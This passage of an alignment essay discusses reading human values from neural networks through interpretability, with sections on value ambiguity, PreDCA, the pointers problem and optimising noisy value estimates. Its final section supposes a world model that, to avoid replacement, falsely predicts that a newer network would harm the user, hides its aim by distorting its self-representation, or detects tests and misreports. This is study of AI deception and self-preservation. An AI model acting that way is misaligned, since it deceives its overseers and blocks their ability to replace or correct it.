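Prior knowledge can resolve some ambiguities that behaviour leaves open. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If the observer knows that Ben hates anchovies, a mistake is more likely. But someone had to infer that dislike from Ben's earlier behaviour, using the same assumption of rationality.

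De Font-Reaulx also points out that people want many things as means to other things. Miriam wants a flu vaccine because she doesn't want flu. Suppose flu is worth −10 to her, and she thinks the vaccine reduces her risk from 30 to 10 percent. Her expected loss falls from 3 to 1, so the vaccine is worth 2 to her. If she thought the vaccine was useless, it would be worth nothing to her, although she would dislike flu just as much. A probe that decoded how much Miriam wants the vaccine would therefore mix her goal with her belief.

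### Does access to the network break the tie?

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only behaviour, but an interpretability researcher can also inspect the network that predicts it. The best argument that this helps is that limited capacity should push a network that predicts many people to learn one shared planner and store each person's goals separately. Suppose each person's habits take 2,000 bits to store, each person's goals take 100, and a planner that works for everyone takes 10,000. For 1,000 people, storing the habits takes 2 million bits, while storing the planner and the goals takes only 110,000. Kobayashi and colleagues' network appears to have learned something like this shared planner with separate goals.

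A shared planner makes it less likely that the network stores a separate list of habits for each person, but it isn't evidence against the anti-rational explanation. Suppose a researcher finds an activation that stands for "red" when the network predicts Ann and "blue" when it predicts Ben, and later machinery that predicts each person will go to that colour. The activation could represent what each person wants, or it could represent what each person most wants to avoid, with the machinery representing an anti-rational planner. Both descriptions fit every weight in the network, so the researcher can't decide between them by inspecting the weights more closely.

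Predictions about other kinds of behaviour may help. If the same activation also makes the network predict that Ann will smile when she reaches the red door and complain when she finds it locked, the first description is much more natural. This inference still assumes, reasonably, that people tend to smile when they get what they want. A network trained on human writing has probably learned that assumption, along with many others that people use to understand one another.

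However, such a network may also have learned people's mistakes about one another. If most writers assume that people who buy lottery tickets are greedy, the network may represent greed when it models a buyer who simply enjoys the draw. The researcher would then have found the writers' assumption about the buyer instead of the buyer's goal. This mistake is hard to notice because the representation would match what most people expect.

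A model may also attribute its own goals to others. In *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), language models negotiated over five issues without knowing each other's priorities. Asked afterwards for their partner's top priority, they were right 51.2 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The researchers then gave the finished transcripts to models that had not taken part but had priorities of their own. These readers identified the negotiator's top priority 66.6 percent of the time when their own priorities matched the negotiator's, and 51.6 percent when theirs were the reverse. The transcripts were the same in both cases, so the readers must have projected some of their own priorities onto the negotiator. The study did not examine activations, but it suggests that a model's representation of a person's goal could contain part of the model's own.

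Existing interpretability results don't settle whether networks generally separate goals from planners. ToMnet separated them only after the researchers restricted its embeddings. Kobayashi and colleagues' agents had different goals but no mistaken beliefs or strong biases, so the results don't show whether a network would separate goals from either.

### An experiment that could decide

A better experiment would use simulated agents whose goals, beliefs and biases the researchers varied independently. Each agent would prefer one of several objects. Some would see the whole grid, while others would see only nearby squares and might go to where an object used to be. Some would plan well, some would ignore anything more than five steps away, and some would follow fixed routes. The researchers would then train a network to predict the agents' moves without any labels.

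They would then train a probe for preferences only on competent agents that see everything, and test it on short-sighted and mistaken ones. If the probe had learned to recognise efficient routes to an object, it would fail on agents that take inefficient routes or go to the wrong place.

Patching would be a stricter test. Suppose Cora prefers the blue object, which is to the west. She saw the red object to the east, but it has since moved north without her noticing. Dan prefers red, and in the episodes the network has processed, he nearly always started by going south. Researchers would take the activations that seem to represent Dan's preference and insert them while the network predicts Cora's next move.

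| Predicted move for Cora | What the patch probably did |
|---|---|
| East | Changed her goal and preserved her mistaken belief |
| North | Changed her goal, but the prediction ignores her belief |
| South | Transferred Dan's habit |
| West | Nothing that affects the prediction |

The test works because each explanation predicts a different move. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) offers a systematic way to find such situations, which is to compare the actions that agents with different goals would take in each state and select the states where those actions differ most. The researchers could extend this method to beliefs and habits, and use layouts that the network never saw in training. They could also make Cora short-sighted and place the red object ten steps to the east. If the patch changed only her goal, she should ignore the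 object, because her planner would still disregard anything that far away.

If Cora usually went east in the original test and ignored the distant object in this one, the network would be keeping goals, beliefs and planning separate, at least for simple agents. The researchers should also include anti-rational agents, which make exactly the same moves as rational agents with the opposite rewards. No probe could identify them from their behaviour, so any that seemed to would be using an accidental clue in the data. The best guess would come from how common they are. If 1 percent of the agents are anti-rational and the possible rewards are otherwise equally common, there is a 99 percent chance that an agent that always goes to the red object wants it. The researchers know the proportion of anti-rational agents in the simulation because they chose it, but nobody can measure it in real people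 by watching them, because someone who always acts against their own wishes behaves exactly like someone who successfully pursues the opposite ones.

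## From a located representation to the values of a particular person

Suppose an experiment like the one with Cora and Dan succeeded on a much larger network, and researchers could read the goals of anyone the network models. A value learner would still have to choose whose goals to read. It would then have to work out what those goals refer to in its own model of the world, and act on them without exploiting any mistakes it made in reading them.

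### Choosing whose values to read

In Hibbard's proposal, the designers choose people by listing their names. Kosoy's proposal, Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA), identifies people by their role in the AI's history. PreDCA relies on Kosoy and Appel's theory of which programs the universe is running.

A precursor is an agent that could have prevented the AI from existing by behaving differently. If Ann switches on the AI, she is a precursor, because its program would never have run if she hadn't. Her cat is also a precursor, since it could have chewed through the power cable, and so are distant aliens who could have invaded Earth first. A murderer in a novel is not a precursor unless something in the world was simulating the character's decisions in detail and the AI's existence depended on them.

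An agent whose existence depends on the AI's behaviour doesn't count as a precursor, so the AI gains nothing by creating people who are easy to satisfy. It also gains nothing by changing Ann's wishes, because the precursor is Ann as she was before the change.

The AI then classifies the precursors. Kosoy suggests using the intelligence measure g, each agent's computing power, and a rough model of humans based on neuroscience. The AI ignores the cat and any earlier AIs, and combines the humans' utility functions. If a hypothesis about the world includes a precursor that looks hostile, the AI discards the whole hypothesis.

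Discarding hypotheses protects against an AI coming to believe that it lives in a simulation. An AI that favours simple explanations might conclude this because a program that simulates its surroundings could be simpler to describe than the real world. The simulators would then be precursors, since they could have chosen not to run the simulation, and the AI might serve them.

A later version, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, looks for a single user. Kosoy imagines the AI being switched on in a room with this person, who sees everything it prints and whose reactions it sees through a camera. Early on, no other agent has such a short causal loop with the AI. If Ann sees its output within a second and a colleague hears about it ten minutes later, a five-second limit on the loop selects Ann. The AI discards any hypothesis with no user or more than one, and infers Ann's values only from the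 time before it began to influence her.

The definitions have several weaknesses. One is that if a hypothesis implies that Ann turns the AI on, supposing that she didn't contradicts the hypothesis, and the theory doesn't specify what follows. Kosoy suggests using a vaguer version of the hypothesis that leaves her choice open.

A critic pointed out that the theory detects programs whose answers the world contains, whether or not the world runs them. For example, a world that tests whether a number is prime also contains the answer to whether it is composite. Kosoy replied that a person involves a great many intermediate computations, so one related answer wouldn't make the theory detect a person who isn't there.

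A hostile simulation might also contain only a sketch of Ann too crude to register as an agent, so the AI could miss her. Kosoy suggests that the detector may have to accept such sketches as possible users. Kosoy also conjectures that two agents built on this theory will reach similar beliefs if they share a universe, most of their evidence and similar starting assumptions. The AI would then accept a simulation hypothesis only if its user would too. The conjecture is unproved and applies only if people resemble the agents in the theory. Kosoy describes the whole proposal as informal.

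The filter can also fail on a trained network, because the network can predict Ann's emails without representing the events that led from her decision to the AI's existence. If those events are missing, changing the modelled Ann's decision won't remove the AI from the model, and the filter will miss her.

An investigator could instead show the network Ann's messages and see which representations respond. But the labels that Prakash and colleagues found, such as "second character", identify a character only within one story. The investigator would still have to show that the network connects Ann's emails, her medical records and a friend's description of her to the same person.

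### Wanting things that may not exist

Rosa leaves a plate of food outside every night because she wants her grandmother's ghost to be happy. The plate is empty every morning because foxes eat the food. A value learner has found its representation of Rosa and correctly read her goal, but its own model of the world contains no ghosts.

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth uses ghosts to illustrate the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue what a person values. People's values concern the actual state of things they infer, such as trees, ghosts and other people's feelings, rather than the raw signals that reach their senses. If Rosa believes in a ghost and wants it to be happy, an AI that merely convinced her that the ghost was happy would not have given her what she wants. An AI that plans with Rosa's model of the world will make wrong predictions, but if it plans with its own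 model, nothing in that model corresponds to what she cares about.

Many values are easier to translate. Wentworth argues that even an alien would recognise trees as a category, because examining one tree helps to predict others. But some values are hard to detect from behaviour. Rosa may care about the happiness of strangers whom none of her choices will ever affect. Nothing in her actions would lead a network to represent this concern, though it might learn about it from what she says.

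The AI researcher Jessica Taylor separates two tasks. Goal inference means using Rosa's actions to work out what she wants, allowing for her mistakes. Ontology identification means finding out what, if anything, in the AI's model corresponds to the things in hers. An AI that skipped the second task and assumed Rosa's concepts matched its own would see a woman feeding foxes. It would have to conclude that she wants to feed them or that she makes the same mistake every night. To explain the mistake, it would need to model her belief in ghosts, so it would have to do the second task after all.

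Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, doubted that ontology identification is worth studying separately. In his view, any method that can infer the goals of people who make systematic mistakes will also have to deal with mismatched models, and goal inference may not be a well-defined problem. Taylor mostly agreed about the overlap but thought ontology identification could be useful by itself. For example, an AI built to make diamonds would need to keep track of what counts as a diamond as it learned new physics.

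In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) studied what happens when an agent replaces the model in which its goal was defined. He looked for a translation between the old and new models that lets each reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. He tested this method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor four squares long and then learns that the corridor has five. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best translation matched the ends to the ends and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old middle squares. If the old squares were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the agent, the new ones would be worth 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3.

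The method works there because both corridors have ends that the agent can see. It could fail badly in Rosa's case. Her model predicts an empty plate when the ghost visits, and the AI's model predicts one when foxes visit. A translation based on matching predictions might equate the ghost with the foxes, and the AI would then try to please her grandmother by attracting more foxes. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and acknowledges that it would take too much computation for large models.

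Abram Demski, who named the pointers problem in earlier posts, argues that no general rule for matching models should settle such cases, because the right answer depends on the person's preferences. If Rosa learned there was no ghost, she might want to honour her grandmother in some other way, or she might stop. A network trained on human writing could help, since it represents ghosts as something people believe in. If it kept Rosa's belief separate from the facts, as the networks in the previous experiments did with Anna's cup, an investigator could see that her wish depends on a belief the network represents as false. The system could then ask what she would want if she knew, instead of translating the wish automatically.

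### Choosing the highest score

Even a good reading of Ann's values will contain errors, and a planner that looks for the highest score tends to select plans whose scores are too high. Suppose it has 1,000 plans whose true values to Ann follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reading adds an independent error with the same distribution to each. The plan with the highest score will have a score of about 4.6 on average but a true value of only about 2.3. That is still much better than a random plan, but the best plan available would be worth about 3.2.

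Rare, large errors are much more dangerous. Suppose Ann's values for ordinary plans range from 0 to 10, and the reading is exactly right for 99.9 percent of all plans. The remaining 0.1 percent would be disastrous for her, but the reading gives each of them a score of 20. If a planner considers any of these plans, it will choose one of them.

| Plans considered | Chance of choosing a disastrous plan |
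|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% |

The reading is equally accurate in every row. Testing it on 100 random plans would probably reveal no errors, but a planner searching 10,000 would almost certainly choose a disastrous one. This is why *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), a follow-up to Wentworth's post, argues that an approximate account of someone's values is almost never good enough to optimise.

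One precaution is to take two readings and use the lower score. If their errors were independent, only one plan in a million would get a falsely high score on both, and a planner with 1,000 plans would choose a disastrous one about 0.1 percent of the time. With 10 million plans, it would again almost always choose one. Two readings from the same network would probably also share many errors, because both depend on what that network has learned about Ann. Another precaution is to limit the search, but this gives up some of the benefit of a powerful planner.

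A reading can also become wrong after researchers have checked it. Suppose every quiet place a network has seen was also empty, and it represents quietness and emptiness with one activation. Researchers correctly find that this activation is involved in predicting that Ann will go somewhere quiet, and they connect it to the planner. The network then learns about libraries that are busy but quiet, and starts to represent the two properties separately. If the old activation now stands only for emptiness, the planner will try to clear people out of a library that is already quiet enough for Ann.

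*Finding Goals in the World Model* proposes to keep estimating the operator's utility function while the world model improves. This would correct outdated estimates if the method for detecting goals worked equally well on every new version of the network. Otherwise, each update could introduce new errors, and the planner would be searching for high scores before anyone had found those errors.

### Redirecting the network's own search

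Wentworth proposes a more direct use for interpretability in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Suppose a trained network contains a general search process that can pursue different targets, and concepts that people can recognise. Researchers would find the search process, find or construct the internal representation of the target they want, and connect the two. The search would then pursue that target instead of whatever goal it learned in training.

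This plan would remove the need to build a separate planner and directly address the danger that training has given the network the wrong goal. It doesn't settle what the right target is. Wentworth thinks a network is more likely to have a usable concept of what its user intends than of "human values". He also expects researchers to have to redirect the search repeatedly during training, before a partly formed search can become dangerous. He doesn't consider the plan robust enough for a superintelligent system, where a slightly wrong target could be catastrophic.

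The experiments on small networks give it some support. Changing one activation could send the maze network to a different place, and Kobayashi and colleagues' adjustments made a network pursue subgoals in new orders. But the networks had already learned to reach these places, and neither experiment gave a network a new kind of goal.

Critics commenting on Wentworth's post argued that efficient searches depend on shortcuts that suit only one goal. A chess engine such as Stockfish has learned to recognise positions that lead to a win. If someone redirected it to finish with as many pawns as possible, its evaluation of positions and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. A redirected AI might therefore be much less capable than one whose shortcuts had developed along with its goal.

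Wentworth replied that some shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the destination is a useful guide wherever the destination is. He also pointed out that people redirect their own planning all the time, as when an office manager must find housing for 13 people at two days' notice. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had raised some of the objections, asked what researchers would redirect if the network kept choosing new subgoals. Wentworth answered that they would change only the outermost goal and let the search set its own subgoals. Shah accepted that a trained network could work this way but still expected real systems to rely more on skills specific to their training.

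The Sokoban network has features of both accounts. Its plans adapt when the targets move, but the weights that construct them are specialised for pushing boxes. Someone could use those weights to redirect a box to another square, but not to carry out Ann's wish for a quiet life. A value learner would need a much more general search, and a representation of Ann's goal in a form the search could use.

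### Is understanding the world model enough?

Thane Ruthenis, an independent alignment researcher, argues that researchers could align an AI if they fully understood its world model, even if they didn't understand its plans and goals. They would train a network to model the world, find the concepts they cared about in it, and use those concepts to define a new agent's goal. That goal could then refer to Ann's actual health, for instance, rather than to a sensor reading that someone could manipulate.

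Ruthenis expects advanced world models to store information in consistent formats, because planning can require facts from any subject. Suppose an AI plays chess against someone while arguing with him. His moves reveal how he thinks, and the argument may distract him from the game, so the AI benefits from keeping what it knows about him together. If the format is consistent, researchers who decoded part of the model could apply what they learned to the rest.

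Ruthenis acknowledges contrary evidence from older language models. After researchers edited a model's record of the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, its answers about the tower placed it in Rome, but its answers about Rome didn't mention the tower. An investigator who edited or read Ann's goal in one place might similarly miss another copy that the network uses in other situations.

One commenter objected that a network can divide the world into concepts in many ways. Several of its concepts may roughly fit "what Ann wants", while the one researchers need may be missing. Training determines which concepts the network forms and how much it uses each, so the method for reading values also has to influence training. Ruthenis conceded that "human values" might be this hard to identify, but expected a target such as "do what I mean" to have a clearer representation.

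The ToMnet and orbit experiments support the objection, because restrictions the researchers chose in both affected how the network organised what it learned. Neither result rules out a clear concept of "what Ann wants" in a network trained only to predict, but both are reasons not to count on one.

*Finding Goals in the World Model* suggests changing the architecture or training so that a network must represent agents in an identifiable form. This might make the system less capable than one trained as a whole, although a modular system might learn from less data. The designers would have to decide in advance how the network should represent a person, and could build in a mistaken theory of people.

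### A precedent in the brain

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, points to evidence that something like this is possible. He argues that much of the brain, including the cortex, starts without knowledge of the world and builds a model from experience. Other parts, including the hypothalamus and brainstem, contain innate circuits that produce basic drives. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, revised 2025) sketches how these circuits might produce compassion and other social reactions.

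The difficulty is similar to the value learner's. The genome can't specify which neurons will represent a particular friend, because that depends on what each person learns. Yet people react strongly when they discover that a friend is happy or in pain. On Byrnes's account, innate circuits must somehow connect to the relevant parts of a learned model that has no labels.

If this is right, it must be possible to find representations of other people's feelings in a learned model. But Byrnes doesn't yet know how the brain does it. In a talk for the Foresight Institute, *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, he asks what innate rewards could produce a desire for revenge or a sense of fairness. He has no good answers, though he is optimistic that they exist and expects them to be more complicated than any he has seen proposed.

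The analogy has limits. People can use their own feelings as a guide to what others feel, but a network trained to predict text or video has no comparable starting point. Social instincts are also inaccurate, since they make people cry over cartoon characters, and they produce spite as well as compassion. They can make someone care about a friend without giving that person an accurate idea of what the friend wants. They also influence a child's learning from the beginning, which again suggests that inspecting a network after training may be too late.

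Byrnes himself doesn't expect interpretability to be enough. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* describes an update to his series. The update treats the size of future systems, their continual learning and competition between developers as unresolved obstacles, and makes designing reward functions a research priority alongside reverse-engineering social instincts.

### Asking the modelled person

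Hibbard instead proposes showing the modelled Ann a possible future and asking her to rate it. This avoids having to find her goal or separate it from her habits, although treating her rating as evidence of her values still assumes that she tries to answer well. She can also judge many specific futures that she would never have thought of when writing down what she wants.

This method uses the AI's predictions and Ann's judgement. She doesn't have to foresee what a new medicine would do, because the AI predicts the result and lets her explore it. Taylor considered a weaker design that chooses the plan with the best consequences according to the person's own model of the world. That design can find plans the person would have missed, but it repeats the person's mistakes about what those plans would do.

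Ann's judgement also has errors. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of two possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world contains a genocide in a distant country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks the two about equally. If the person gives low rankings to a few other worlds whose pictures show news reports of mass graves, the AI may learn that people prefer genocides to go unreported. The rankings misrepresent the person's values because they depend on what the person noticed.

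Hibbard's interactive display would let Ann look around instead of relying on pictures that someone else has chosen, but it covers only a short period at the end of each simulated future, and she can't inspect everything. A planner that searches enough futures will find some that look much better to her than they are. The 2021 follow-up to Wentworth's post makes the same point about any system that uses a human model as a judge, since even a perfect model of Ann would select futures by how good they look to her.

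The real model would be imperfect too. Hibbard's agent would question it about futures unlike anything in the record it learned from, so it would be most likely to make errors on the questions that matter most. If the network lacked information about Ann, it might answer as a typical person would. It might also predict what she would say to be polite. Either answer could sound convincing, and the designers would have no independent way to check it.

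Hibbard argues that the agent would not cause human extinction, because every sane person would give extinction nearly the lowest possible rating. This is a reasonable claim about people who understand what they are rating. The argument is weaker if a future looks pleasant during the period people are shown but leads to extinction later, or if the model misrepresents how people would react.

People also change, and new people are born, so the agent's initial list and values eventually go out of date. Hibbard considers relearning the values periodically and letting the people on the current list decide by consensus who should be on the next one. He warns that letting the agent's utility function change could introduce risks.

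An investigator could ask a modelled person to rate futures and also read her beliefs from the network. Suppose the modelled Ann rates a future at 0.9 because she believes its people are free to leave their town, while the network predicts that the gates are locked. An investigator who could read that belief would know not to trust the rating, and the system could show Ann the locked gates and ask again. Researchers currently know more about how networks represent beliefs than about how they represent goals, so checking what a modelled person has misunderstood may be more practical than reading everything she wants. The check would only work on beliefs that the investigator thought to examine, or that a program could automatically compare with the network's own predictions.

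### When the world model has an aim of its own

All of these methods could fail, even after identifying the right person and describing her values accurately, if the world model ran a search that served a purpose other than prediction. *Finding Goals in the World Model* distinguishes this from a less dangerous situation, in which the network represents harmful agents, such as a poisoner, only to predict them. In that case, correctly identifying the operator would prevent a value learner from adopting the poisoner's goals.

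A network with its own aim could mislead the planner without any change to Ann's goals. Suppose it aims to avoid replacement. It predicts accurately in 10,000 tests, but when the planner considers installing a newer network, it falsely predicts that the replacement will harm Ann. The planner correctly applies her values to this prediction and keeps the old network.

Gillen and colleagues thought a world model was more likely to represent harmful agents than to acquire a harmful aim of its own, but they were unsure. By the end of the project, Gillen had come to see misaligned goals inside the system as its main problem. The shortcuts that speed up the planner's search could also develop such goals. One suggestion was to apply the agent detector to the world model's representation of itself. That would help only if the representation were accurate, and a network trying to hide its aim might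 distort it.

Kosoy hopes to avoid the problem with a learning algorithm that provably converges on the right hypothesis. A hostile search could then appear only inside a hypothesis about the world, where PreDCA's filters could remove it. A critic replied that a practical learning process might contain a hostile search in the part that updates its hypotheses. Kosoy answered that the proof would have to cover the actual algorithm, including the side effects of running it. Researchers have no such proof for today's neural networks.

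One could test a trained network by asking about a past event while varying what the reader plans to do with the answer. For example, the network could estimate the probability that it rained in a town yesterday, first for a reader who will only record the answer and then for one who will replace the network if it rained. If the reader's plans are chosen at random, they are unrelated to the weather, so a network that only predicts should give the same probability both times. A difference would be a reason to look for a search that takes the effects of the answer into account. Equal answers would be weaker evidence against such a search, because the network might detect the test or misreport only when the stakes were higher.
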